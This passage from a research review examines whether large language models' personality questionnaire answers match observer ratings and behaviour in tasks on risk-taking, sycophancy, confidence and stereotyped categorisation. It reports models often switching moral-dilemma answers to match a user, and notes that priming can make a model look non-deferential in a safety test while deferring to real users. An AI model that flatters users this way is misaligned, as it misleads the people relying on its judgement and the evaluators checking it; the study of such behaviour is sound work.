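| Openness | −0.25 / 0.48 | −0.16 / 0.55 | −0.23 / 0.44 | 1.28 / 0.68 | 1.08 / 0.36 | 1.26 / 0.85 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.47 / 0.43 | 0.32 / 0.61 | 0.41 / 0.45 | 1.44 / 0.84 | 1.29 / 0.40 | 1.27 / 0.89 |
| Extraversion | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.90 | 0.78 / 0.60 | 0.91 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.72 |
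| Agreeableness | 0.63 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.80 | 0.58 / 0.78 | 1.19 / 0.47 | 1.09 / 0.39 | 1.20 / 0.69 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 / 0.42 | 0.15 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.59 | 1.07 / 0.38 | 0.82 / 0.49 | 1.00 / 0.42 |

The observer agents had the smaller gap in all 15 comparisons and the higher rank correlation in 12. Self-reports had the higher correlation for extraversion in GPT-4o (0.79 against 0.76) and Llama 3 (0.78 against 0.60), and for conscientiousness in GPT-4o (by 0.04).

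Extraversion is easy to see in a conversation. If an agent's prompt describes it as silent and timid and it gives short, hesitant replies, its self-report and the human ratings will both be low on extraversion. A self-report that merely repeats the prompt can therefore rank agents correctly if the prompt also shaped the dialogue. Openness is harder to express while discussing a work budget or an overgrown lawn, and the self-reports of openness rank agents in slightly the wrong order.

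Sixteen subjects are too few for fine comparisons. For openness in GPT-4o, the approximate 95% intervals are −0.66 to 0.28 for self-report and −0.02 to 0.79 for observers, so even this large difference is uncertain. The three exceptions could easily be due to chance, as could several of the observers' smaller advantages. The consistent direction across traits and models is better evidence than any single figure, although the models' results are not fully independent.

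The human ratings were noisy. The two human ratings of each subject correlated at 0.73 for extraversion but only 0.31 for openness. Averaging the two openness ratings gives a reliability of about 0.47, so even a perfect measure of openness would be expected to correlate with that average at no more than about 0.69. For agreeableness the limit is 0.86, and the ratings from GPT-4o's observers correlated with the human average at 0.85.

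The comparison's design also favours the observer agents, because they and the human raters based their ratings on dialogues, while the subjects answered from their prompts. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure how an agent comes across in conversation. But some of the observers' advantage may come from having read the same kind of text as the human raters, including any dialogues that were unrepresentative of the agent.

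### Absolute and rank agreement

The gaps and the rank correlations answer different questions. Suppose that human raters and two questionnaires score the agreeableness of five chatbots, with these invented results:

| | Chatbot 1 | Chatbot 2 | Chatbot 3 | Chatbot 4 | Chatbot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Questionnaire A | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
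| Questionnaire B | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

Questionnaire A's scores are off by two points for every chatbot, but they rank the chatbots correctly, so its rank correlation is 1. Questionnaire B's scores are off by only 0.48 points on average, but they rank the chatbots in reverse order, so its rank correlation is −1. B better estimates how agreeable these chatbots are in general, but a developer who wants to pick the most agreeable one should use A, because B would lead them to pick the least agreeable.

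For extraversion in Llama 3, the observer agents' ratings were closer than the self-reports to the human ratings (0.72 points away, against 0.92), but they ranked the chatbots less accurately. The claim that "observer ratings align better with human ratings" therefore holds here for the level of the scores but not for the ranking.

An agent whose prompt describes an extreme character will often rate itself 1 or 5, while people and observer agents who read a polite conversation may choose ratings near the middle. The gap between people's and observers' ratings can therefore also be small when neither can tell one agent from another. This can't fully explain the small gaps for agreeableness, where the rank correlations were 0.78 to 0.85. It is a plausible explanation for neuroticism in Qwen2.5, where the observers' gap was 0.49 but their rank correlation was only 0.25.

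### Direction of the self-report bias

On average, GPT-4o observers rated the subjects 0.91 points higher on agreeableness than the subjects rated themselves, and 0.39 points higher on conscientiousness. The agreeableness difference is slightly more than one standard deviation. Differences for the other three traits were 0.20 points or less and not statistically significant. Huang and Hadfi note that people's self-ratings differ from close acquaintances' ratings of them by less than 0.3 standard deviations on every trait.

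A model that rates itself as less agreeable than others find it may be reflecting its prompt rather than being modest. One agent, a 29-year-old called Ethan, had a prompt that set agreeableness to the lowest level, and he rated his own agreeableness at 1.7. In a conversation about how to divide resources on a project, he was unadventurous and unsure of himself, but he apologised for not being more help and accepted his mentor's suggestion. The 15 observers rated his agreeableness at 3.0 on average.

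Ethan's self-report matched his instructions, but his behaviour was milder than both. Huang and Hadfi suspect that alignment training, which teaches models to act as users prefer, biases the self-reports. It seems at least as likely that this training affects the conversations, so that GPT-4o can describe itself as cold when a prompt says so but has difficulty treating someone coldly. In that case, the self-report may be an unbiased description of the assigned character, even though it does not reflect the shift in behaviour.

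The observers could also contribute to the difference in agreeableness. They opened every conversation, and Ethan's mentor was reassuring and complimentary throughout, which gave him little reason to be disagreeable. A generous rater would raise the scores further. The difference appeared in all three models and persisted when the researchers reworded the character descriptions, reversed the rating scale or presented all 50 items at once. These checks make it unlikely that the wording caused the difference, but they do not show whether the subjects behaved differently or the observers rated them generously.

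### Averaging five to seven observers

To measure the benefit of extra observers, Huang and Hadfi drew random groups of one to 15 from each subject's observers and averaged their ratings. The correlations of these averages with both the assigned level and the self-report rose quickly, then levelled off at about five to seven observers. The correlations for conscientiousness improved sharply up to five observers, while those for neuroticism took more than seven to settle and those for openness hardly improved.

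Huang and Hadfi compare this number with the roughly five people in the innermost circle of a human social network. Ordinary averaging is enough to explain it. Suppose that any two observers of the same subject correlate at 0.50. The reliability of an average of k observers is then

reliability = 0.50k ÷ (1 + 0.50(k − 1))

which is 0.50 for one observer, 0.83 for five, 0.88 for seven and 0.94 for 15. Correlations with another measure grow with the square root of reliability, so they would rise by 29% between one observer and five but by less than 4% between seven and 15. The best number for another study depends on how well its observers agree and what each one costs.

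Averaging removes only errors that differ between observers. If all 15 observers are too generous, their average rating will be too high. Huang and Hadfi stated in their preprint that using five to seven observers reduces systematic biases, but they correctly explained in the published version that averaging cannot remove them.

This limit matters because the 15 observers were a single model in 15 roles. The roles did have some effect. Colleagues rated subjects slightly higher on conscientiousness than friends or relatives did, and relatives rated them higher on agreeableness than colleagues did. But each subject was also told whether it was talking to a cousin or a manager, so its behaviour may have changed with the relationship.

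### Habits that observers and subjects share

In the main experiment, GPT-4o played the subjects and the observers and wrote their relationships and scenarios. If it has a characteristic way of portraying a shy person, another copy may recognise that portrayal more easily than a human reader would. Observer ratings would then follow the assigned trait levels closely without showing that people would see the same differences.

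The human ratings are the best protection against this problem, and they support the observer agents' ratings well for agreeableness but much more weakly for openness and neuroticism. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets such scores more cautiously, treating an LLM judge's ratings as estimates of the personality a reader would perceive in the text, not as measurements of an agent's true personality. It also compares two independent judge models.

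Using judges from several companies helps, but their ratings may still be biased in similar ways. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro as raters and found high agreement among them (0.90). They warned that this could reflect shared biases, so they asked five psychologists to rate 20 of the same texts. Agreement between the average human and average model ratings was 0.95, although the 95% interval ran from 0.57 to 0.99.

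### Designed and undesigned personality

Huang and Hadfi assigned a personality to every subject in their experiment, so their correlations, like those of Serapio-García and colleagues, concern characters the researchers created rather than GPT-4o's own traits. Zou and colleagues' chatbots also had designed personalities, which suits the study's purpose because developers want to know how users will perceive the chatbots they design.

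*Stable Personas* includes a comparison with models that had no assigned character. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues measured characteristics of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) on a 12-item scale that runs from 0 to 36 and has matching self-report and observer forms. They gave seven models either a description of a person with low, moderate or high levels of these characteristics or no description. Each model wrote an account of a typical workday and completed the self-report form. Three of the seven models also served as raters and scored the accounts without seeing the descriptions.

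| Assigned level | Self-report | Observer rating |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Moderate | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| High | 29.0 | 20.0 |
| None | 14.7 | 2.2 |

Both methods put the four conditions in the same order, so a rank correlation across the four averages would be perfect. When given no description, the models reported a moderate level of ADHD characteristics, but the raters found almost none in the models' texts, and this gap of 12.5 points was the largest of the four. Only two of the 20 texts that the psychologists checked came from this condition, so the low observer score depends mainly on the LLM raters. A model with no character has no real workday to describe, and the one it invents may leave out the lapses of attention that the questionnaire asks about.

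The assigned description accounted for 92% of the variance in self-reports and 90% in observer ratings. Differences between the seven models accounted for 0.3% and 2.6%, respectively. A correlation over all these runs would therefore almost entirely reflect the descriptions and provide very little evidence about whether, say, Claude and Gemini differ in how they report.

Self-reports and observer ratings diverged in longer conversations, even when the models had a description. Over 18 turns with a neutral partner, self-reports from models with a high assigned level stayed nearly the same (28.2 after six turns and 28.4 at the end), while observer ratings fell from 17.5 to 14.0. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues note that the topic may have drifted away from anything relevant to ADHD, or that the raters may judge longer texts differently. The models could still consult the description each time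 they filled in the form, so their self-reports could stay the same whether or not their conversation had changed.

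## Questionnaire scores compared with behaviour in psychological tasks

Some psychological tasks record choices directly, such as how many cards a player will risk turning over, rather than relying on an observer's impression of a conversation. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared models' questionnaire scores with their choices in four such tasks and found almost no dependable relation. A second study by the same group, published in June 2026, examined whether the choice of questionnaire and the test procedure explained this result. It found substantial agreement under some conditions, though part of it arose because the questionnaire changed the models' behaviour.

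### Four tasks and 12 models

Han and colleagues tested six small instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and six large ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B. Each model answered the 44-item BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. The researchers ran each model three times with every combination of three system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and three temperatures (settings for how random the model's word choice is), for a total of 27 runs per model. One system prompt was empty, and the others were "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions".

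The models then did four tasks under the same settings:

- Risk-taking. In the Columbia Card Task, 32 cards lie face down and the model decides how many to turn over. Good cards earn points, while a bad card costs points and ends the game. The score is the number of cards.
- Social bias. In a text version of the Implicit Association Test, the model assigns one of two groups, such as "Black" or "White", to each word in a list that includes "peace", "violence" and "joy". Scores run from −1 to 1, and zero means no preference.
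- Honesty. The model answers a factual question in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. It then sees its answer again and gives a second rating. One score measures overconfidence, and another measures inconsistency between the two ratings.
- Sycophancy. The model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then faces the same dilemma with a user who favours the opposite answer. The score is the share of answers it changes to match the user.

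The task names are broader than what the tasks measure. The "honesty" task measures how accurately a model estimates its own knowledge, not whether it lies. The Implicit Association Test infers people's automatic associations from their reaction times, but the model only picks a group for each word, and its instructions include no neutral option.

### Scoring by the direction of each association

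Han and colleagues used research on people to set the expected direction of each association between a trait and a task score. In the table, a plus sign means that people high in the trait should score higher on the task.

| Task score | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards turned over | + | − | + | − | ? | − |
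| Stereotyped pairings | − | − | + | − | + | − |
| Overconfidence | − | − | + | − | + | − |
| Inconsistent confidence | − | − | − | − | + | − |
| Sycophancy | − | ? | + | + | + | + |

This makes 28 pairs with a clear expectation. Some expectations are based on loosely related evidence. For example, several of the studies cited for sycophancy are about how job applicants present themselves in interviews.

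For each model and task, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts the task score from the questionnaire scores. A trait and task counted as aligned if the trait's coefficient had the expected sign, regardless of its size. A model with every sign right would score 100%, and random signs would give about 50%.

Strictly speaking, this does not test convergent validity, because agreeableness and sycophancy are different tendencies that are somewhat correlated in people. A questionnaire could measure a model's agreeableness perfectly and still fail this test if agreeable models are no more likely than others to change their answers to moral dilemmas.

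About 24% of the associations between questionnaire scores and task behaviour were statistically significant. Chance alone would make about 5% significant at the conventional threshold, so the two were probably related. However, 52% of the significant associations had the expected sign, which is close to random, and the direction could reverse between groups of models. Higher self-reported agreeableness was significantly associated with less sycophancy among the small models but with more among the large ones.

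Most of the smaller models scored between 43% and 50% for alignment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64%, GPT-4o 68% and Qwen3 235B 82% (23 of the 28 pairs). Only Qwen's 95% interval excluded 50%. With 12 models, the chance that at least one such interval would lie wholly above 50% by luck is roughly one in four. In the second study, the average correlation between Qwen3 235B's Big Five scores and its behaviour was only about 0.08.

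### Agreeable and disciplined characters

Han and colleagues also tried to change the traits directly. In one experiment they told each model to be an "agreeable, supportive, compassionate" character, or a similar one, and measured self-reported traits and sycophancy. In another they told it to be a disciplined, goal-oriented character and measured self-reported traits and risk-taking. They used three styles of prompt from earlier research, each with three sets of adjectives.

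They then reversed the usual analysis and tested how well each score predicted whether a run had been assigned the agreeable character. Self-reported agreeableness predicted this strongly, and sycophancy hardly at all. The logistic regression coefficients were 3.95 for agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy. An agreeableness score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the model was playing the agreeable character by about 52, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03. The coefficients do not show how far the scores moved, because a small but very consistent shift in agreeableness could also produce a large coefficient.

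The pattern held for all three prompt styles, with coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4 for agreeableness and −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy, although at least one sycophancy result was significant. Risk-taking did not distinguish the disciplined character from the default. Even the questionnaires did not separate the traits cleanly, because conscientiousness scores distinguished the disciplined character better (4.2 to 4.8) than self-regulation scores did (2.2 to 2.9).

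These results seem to conflict with the social media test by Serapio-García and colleagues, in which prompts strongly affected the posts that models wrote, but the behavioural measures were very different. The social media task involved writing in character, and a model has many ways to make a post sound agreeable. The sycophancy task allows only yes or no, and its instructions call for the most ethical answer. A compassionate character has no obvious reason to change its mind about a dilemma because a user disagrees.

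### Two objections to the first study

Broad traits predict single tasks poorly in people too. Correlations between questionnaires and laboratory tasks rarely exceed 0.20, so perfect alignment is not a realistic standard for models. If a model had a true correlation of 0.10 between a trait and a task, in the same direction as people, an estimate from 27 runs would have the right sign only about 69% of the time. For a true correlation of 0.20, the figure is 84%. The 64% and 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o are therefore compatible with both random signs and weak, human-like associations. The smaller models' results, which stayed at or below 50%, are harder to reconcile with human-like associations.

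The other objection is that the 27 runs used as respondents may barely differ in agreeableness. A higher temperature makes a model's answers more variable, and "You are a helpful assistant" hardly gives it a different personality than an empty prompt does. Han and colleagues themselves found that instruction tuning makes self-reports more uniform. The instruction-tuned versions of six base models varied 40% less on the Big Five and 45% less on self-regulation than the base models did.

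Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) addressed both objections in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They also noted that the first study had given the questionnaires and tasks in separate conversations, so only matching settings connected a model's answers to its later choices.

Kocielnik and colleagues' own data support the objection about respondents. When a model answered the BFI twice under matched settings, once in each type of conversation, the two scores correlated at only 0.01 for openness and 0.10 for neuroticism, with the other traits in between. By the correction formula given earlier, a reliability of 0.10 limits the expected correlation with even a perfect behavioural measure to about 0.32, and a reliability of 0.01 limits it to 0.10. The researchers argue that noise cannot explain the weak Big Five results, because the scales had acceptable values of Cronbach's alpha,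 but a high alpha within one sitting does not show that the same differences between runs would recur.

### Intentions in place of broad traits

Kocielnik and colleagues replaced the Big Five with the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed to explain how beliefs lead to action. According to the theory, the most direct cause of a behaviour is the intention to carry it out. That intention depends on the person's attitude to the behaviour, the social pressure they feel (the subjective norm), and how much control they believe they have over it (perceived behavioural control).

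Each intention item in the new study names a specific action, context and time. One asks whether the model plans to keep to "a loss-averse strategy" for the next 20 rounds of the Columbia Card Task. The BFI item "I see myself as someone who is talkative", by contrast, could apply anywhere. In people, specific items predict behaviour much better than broad ones. Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, reviewed 185 studies and found that the theory accounted for 27% of the variance in behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues use this review to set a benchmark correlation of about 0.47 between intention and behaviour.

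An intention to turn over few cards also matches the number of cards turned over much more closely in content than any broad trait does. The questionnaire and the task therefore come closer to measuring the same thing, although what they measure is a plan for one game rather than a lasting tendency.

The researchers kept versions of the four tasks and wrote questionnaires about two policies for each.

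| Task | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Loss-averse strategy | Gain-seeking strategy |
| Sycophancy | Independent judgement | Deferring to the user when uncertain |
| Honesty | Calibrated confidence | Keeping confidence stable |
| Social bias | Unbiased categorisation | Fast, intuitive categorisation |

The study covered 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B. None is among the strongest models of late 2026. The design varied the questionnaire (Big Five or planned behaviour), whether the questionnaire and task were in the same conversation, and the source of variation between runs (27 combinations of settings or 30 personas). The self-report prompts for planned behaviour also included instructions to answer as a study participant and not to mention being an AI, so the models were partly playing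 a role even without a persona.

### Results within one conversation

When settings were the source of variation and everything took place in one conversation, the correlation between the planned-behaviour questionnaire and behaviour averaged 0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, which is within the human range. Including the social bias task, where the correlation was negative, reduces the average to 0.25. The best Big Five trait for each of the three tasks correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 or 0.07. Only three of the 88 Big Five correlations were significant, fewer than expected by chance, and two of the three had the wrong sign.

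The planned-behaviour averages combine models with very different results. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.75 across all four tasks and Qwen3 235B averaged 0.72, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged −0.53. Of 66 possible correlations outside the social bias task, 33 were significantly positive and nine were significantly negative.

The correlations also depend on which component is compared with behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues named a theoretically primary component for each task, but for sycophancy and risk-taking these gave correlations of only 0.19 and 0.14. The higher correlations of 0.47 and 0.22 are for intention, which the theory treats as the general predictor. Their main text pairs risk-taking with perceived control and honesty with attitude, but an appendix pairs honesty with perceived control and risk-taking with attitude, which had a correlation of only 0.02.

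Pooling runs about two policies creates a larger problem for the comparison between the two questionnaires. For planned behaviour, the researchers combined 27 runs about each policy and scored how closely the behaviour followed the policy in the questionnaire. Models often rate one policy much higher than the other and also follow one much more closely. That difference alone can create a high correlation across the 54 runs. The Big Five questionnaire is not about either policy, so its scores varied only with the settings, which produced almost no repeatable differences.

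In the published scatter plots for honesty, sycophancy and social bias, each panel contains two separate clouds of points, one per policy, with no smooth trend across them. A correlation of 0.95 for one model on one task may therefore reflect only the single observation that the model better follows the policy it prefers. That observation is useful, but it is far less evidence than 54 independent respondents would provide. The human benchmark of 0.47 also compares different people, while these correlations compare runs of the same model.

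Kocielnik and colleagues reduced this problem by calculating, for each setting, how much self-report and behaviour each differed between the two policies, and then correlating those differences. The correlation between intention and risk-taking rose to 0.46, while the correlation for sycophancy disappeared (−0.02). The check does not suit honesty, because its two policies are not opposites. So although risk-taking has the weakest main result of the three tasks, it has the best evidence that stronger intentions go with more of the intended behaviour.

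The researchers defend the unequal comparison by saying that they wanted to test the advantage of specific wording. That is reasonable for deciding which questionnaire a developer should use for a known task, but the comparison provides less evidence about whether models have broad traits.

### Results across separate conversations

In practice, a developer would give a questionnaire during testing to predict behaviour in later conversations that do not contain it. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The last column shows the same test with personas instead of settings.

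| Task and component | Same conversation, settings | Separate conversations, settings | Separate conversations, personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy, intention | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Risk-taking, intention | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Social bias, intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

The correlation mostly remained for honesty but disappeared for sycophancy. The honesty average depends heavily on three models: Llama 3.3 70B (0.97), Qwen3 235B (0.95) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.86). Seven of the other eight models had correlations of 0.15 or below. The averaging method gives extra weight to extreme correlations. A regression that pools the models gives a slope of 0.34.

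Across all tasks, only two of the 11 models had an average correlation clearly above zero in separate conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5's average fell slightly, from 0.75 to 0.65, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Qwen3 235B's average fell from 0.72 to −0.14 despite a correlation of 0.95 for honesty, so a model's self-reports can be informative about one task and misleading about others.

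Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to how firmly each behaviour is fixed outside the conversation. The correlation between models' behaviour with and without the questionnaire in view was 0.98 for social bias, 0.45 for honesty and −0.02 for sycophancy, which matches the order in which agreement survived. Risk-taking fits less well. It was almost as consistent as honesty (0.41), but its correlation with intention was only 0.12.

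Noise may be part of the reason, since self-reports about risk-taking correlated at only 0.23 between the two types of conversation. If 0.23 and 0.41 are treated as the reliabilities of the self-reports and the behaviour, correcting the observed correlation of 0.12 for noise gives 0.12 ÷ √(0.23 × 0.41) = 0.39. These reliabilities are probably too low because they also include the questionnaire's effect on the behaviour, so 0.39 is probably an overestimate. The same correction could not produce a positive correlation for sycophancy, because the observed correlation is not positive.

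### A self-report that causes the behaviour it predicts

The models' behaviour helps explain the loss of agreement on sycophancy. The next table shows how often they deferred to the user and how many cards they turned over, depending on what came before the task in the same conversation.

| Before the task | Answers changed to match the user | Cards turned over |
|---|---|---|
| No questionnaire | 55% | 8.9 |
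| Big Five questionnaire | 17% | 13.2 |
| Questionnaire on independent judgement, or on a loss-averse strategy | 0% | 8.1 |
| Questionnaire on deferring, or on a gain-seeking strategy | 43% | 18.9 |

A language model generates each response from all the text already in the conversation. When the questionnaire comes before the first dilemma, that text includes 13 statements about "independent judgement" and the model's own ratings of them. The prompt doesn't instruct the model to act on those ratings, but the model changes none of its answers to suit the user, compared with more than half without the questionnaire. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never deferred with the questionnaire in the conversation, but deferred in most dilemmas without it.

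This effect is called priming. It produces a correlation in the following way:

1. The questionnaire names a policy, and the model rates how strongly it intends to follow it.
2. The policy and the ratings stay in the conversation.
3. The model's choices move towards the policy, to a degree that differs between the two policies.
4. If the policy with the higher ratings is also the one that the model follows more closely, self-report and behaviour correlate across the combined runs.

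None of these steps requires a lasting tendency. In the model of trait, method and error, priming acts like a method effect that both measures share, but unlike an ordinary bias, it changes the behaviour under study. A model questioned about sycophancy and then tested in the same conversation could show no deference in a safety test, even though it would often defer to real users. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore recommend separate conversations for tests meant to predict behaviour after release.

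The Big Five row is surprising because that questionnaire reduced deference from 55% to 17% and increased risk-taking by about half, although it mentions neither deference nor cards. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that answering it makes traits and values more prominent, which then influences the model's choices. Having the questionnaire in the conversation affected those choices, but small differences in its scores did not predict them.

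With the planned-behaviour questionnaire, it is unclear whether the model's ratings affect its behaviour or only the wording of the items does, because the experiment changed both together. A researcher could separate them by inserting randomly chosen ratings into the conversation before the task. If behaviour followed the random ratings, the model would be keeping to what it had apparently said. If behaviour followed the policy named in the items regardless of the ratings, the questionnaire would be acting as a weak instruction.

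None of the questionnaires changed social bias much, which shows that the effect of priming depends on the task. Honesty increased in some models and decreased in others.

### Personas and the variation between runs

Kocielnik and colleagues used personas partly to answer the objection that settings create too little variation. They took 30 short descriptions from PersonaHub, a large collection of synthetic characters, and chose them to differ as much as possible in wording. Examples are "A former Olympic discus thrower" and "A bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians".

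The personas made self-reports more repeatable. The correlation between a model's scores in the two types of conversation rose from 0.53 to 0.67 for intention and from 0.01 to 0.61 for openness. But no model that had lacked agreement between self-reports and behaviour across separate conversations gained it. The two models that had it kept it, but it fell from 0.65 to 0.40 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.66 to 0.50 for Llama 3.3 70B.

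The researchers conclude that developers who give a chatbot a persona may change how it describes itself without changing how it acts. That fits the first study, where descriptions of an agreeable character had little effect on choices. But the PersonaHub characters are a weak test, because most of the descriptions give an occupation or an interest, such as throwing the discus, which is little help in predicting whether someone defers to others or gambles. The spread of intention scores within each model grew by only about a quarter, and the increase was not statistically significant. Researchers who give one model detailed personas with varied traits can find strong agreement between questionnaire scores and behaviour.

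The results for openness are more informative because the personas did create repeatable differences in that trait. Within one conversation, openness correlated with risk-taking at 0.21, which is about as high as such correlations usually get in people. Theory also predicts that openness is associated with honesty and social bias, but those correlations were −0.08 and 0.09, with signs adjusted so that positive values agree with theory. A lack of variation therefore does not fully explain the near-zero results for the Big Five, although one of the three openness correlations is what a human study might have found.

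The results differ again when models are compared with each other. Across the 11 models, those with higher average neuroticism turned over fewer cards (a standardised slope of 0.63 in the expected direction). More open models showed more social bias, the opposite of what theory predicts. Eleven models are too few to settle either point, but correlations across runs of one model cannot be used in place of correlations across models.

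### The inverse result for social bias

The correlation for social bias is the most stable in the second study and the hardest to interpret. Intention and behaviour correlated at −0.59 in the same conversation and −0.66 in separate ones, and personas made no difference. Kocielnik and colleagues included the task as a control because the Theory of Planned Behavior covers deliberate actions, and implicit bias is supposed not to be under deliberate control. They interpret the negative correlation as compensatory effort, a pattern in some research on people in which those strongly motivated to suppress bias show more of it. On this account, safety training teaches models to endorse fairness but leaves stereotyped associations in place.

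They count the negative correlations as consistent with theory. Of 77 results, they list 41 significant ones as successes, and eight of those are negative correlations. Yet they leave the task out of the average of 0.40, which would be 0.25 if it were included. By their own account, correlations between explicit and implicit measures in people are usually weakly positive, at 0.15 to 0.25, and only sometimes negative. An expectation that allows for a weak positive correlation, none or a negative one is very hard to contradict. By Campbell and Fiske's criteria, a negative correlation would be a failure to converge.

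The scoring is a simpler explanation than compensatory effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives stereotyped answers 85% of the time whatever questionnaire it has seen. It then scores 0.15 for following the "unbiased" policy and 0.85 for following the "fast, intuitive" policy. The model rates its intention to be unbiased at 6.5 out of 7 and its intention to be intuitive at 4.5.

| Policy in the questionnaire | Stated intention | Stereotyped answers | Score for following the policy |
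|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 6.5 | 85% | 0.15 |
| Fast, intuitive | 4.5 | 85% | 0.85 |

Across many runs with slight random variation, the correlation between intention and score would be close to −1, even though the model's behaviour never changed. The real data resemble this example. Behaviour was almost the same with and without a questionnaire, and the scatter plots show one cloud of points for each policy. With unadjusted bias scores and matched pairs of runs, the correlation became weakly positive, at 0.16. The two Claude models may have the most extreme correlations, at −0.97 and −0.95, only because they rate unbiased categorisation above intuitive categorisation much more consistently than the other models do.

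The evidence still shows that models say they intend to categorise words without bias and then categorise them along stereotyped lines. This failure of self-report matters to anyone who wants to check a model for bias with a questionnaire. It does not show that models with a stronger intention to be fair are more biased. A test of that would require comparing the unadjusted bias of models with stronger and weaker intentions. The second study's comparison between models cannot serve as that test, because the scores for following two opposite policies largely cancel out when averaged.

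In an independent study, *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores were moderately reliable across different wordings of the items and prompts, but they did not match the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, and some correlations were negative. A developer could use a negative correlation by reversing the score, but only if its sign were the same across models and tasks, which neither Jung and colleagues nor Kocielnik and colleagues have established.

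## Self-descriptions compared with matching scenarios and recorded agent behaviour

A broad questionnaire and a single task usually differ in both topic and method. Questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior avoid the difference in topic by covering one specific task. Other researchers have kept the general question and built the behavioural test from the same content.

### From questionnaire statement to scenario

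Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, a study led from Google Research, used questionnaires on four traits: empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. After removing duplicates and filler they had 260 statements. A statement about being future-oriented, which counts against impulsiveness, shows how they turned statements into scenarios:

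1. They reworded the statement as advice: "I recommend that a person should be future oriented."
2. They wrote a message from a user who faces a matching dilemma. This user has enough savings either to pay more into a pension for a few years or to travel for a year while still young.
3. They defined two actions. Investing the money supports the statement, and taking the year off opposes it.

The first step removes ambiguity about which advice would match a self-description. For example, a model may say that it puts itself in other people's shoes. If a student then asks it whether to help a friend study or sleep before an exam, the model could side with either the student or the friend and still be consistent with its self-description. Other statements, such as one about sweating when anxious, cannot be turned into advice at all. The researchers dropped 105 of the 260 statements for such reasons.

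Gemini 3 wrote 16 scenarios for each of the remaining 155 statements, 2,480 in total. Three people checked that each scenario was a real dilemma and that one action was evidence for the statement and the other evidence against it. The researchers kept the 2,262 scenarios that all three approved. To test whether the checkers were paying attention, the researchers shuffled the statements for 100 scenarios. The rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%, and the mismatched pairs that passed happened to fit. For each scenario, ten people from a pool of 550, mostly in the United States and Britain, then chose the better action.

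The 25 models ranged from the very small Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. Each model replied to every scenario 20 times in its own words, and an LLM judge matched each reply to one of the two actions. The behavioural score is the share of replies that recommend the action expressing the trait.

### Self-reports and advice in level and in rank

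For the self-reports, the models rated their agreement with the reworded statements from 1 to 7. These statements describe the advice a model gives, which is also what the scenarios test. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared the two only on scenarios where less than 70% of people agreed on the better action. This filter removes most cases where a model may rightly depart from its usual advice. For example, a model that usually recommends seeing the other person's side may advise against it when that person is plainly in the wrong.

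The levels disagreed most clearly for impulsiveness. All 25 models rated themselves below 4, the midpoint of the scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 said to book. All ten people said to wait, and the filter excluded the scenario because they were unanimous.

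However, the level comparison depends on how the scenarios were written, because a set of dilemmas has no natural equivalent to the midpoint of a rating scale. Gemini 3 had instructions to make both actions plausible, and if it had given waiting slightly worse consequences in each scenario, every model would have looked more impulsive. A model can sincerely recommend thinking before acting as a general rule and still have good reasons to act quickly in many of these cases.

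Comparing how the models rank is a better test, because the ranking would not change if the scenarios shifted every model's score equally. Self-reports often failed to predict which models would give more empathetic, assertive or impulsive advice, and the relation was even weaker when the researchers included all the scenarios. The evidence is a set of scatter plots, which are hard to compare with the correlations of up to 0.20 usually found between questionnaires and tasks in people. With 25 models, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear negative about one time in six.

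The reason is probably not a lack of differences between models. The models do resemble one another. Even where people were evenly divided, on average 83% of replies pooled from ten model families recommended the same action. But *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, a summary for Google's research site (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry, 2026), reports that even leading models differed substantially in which traits their advice favoured.

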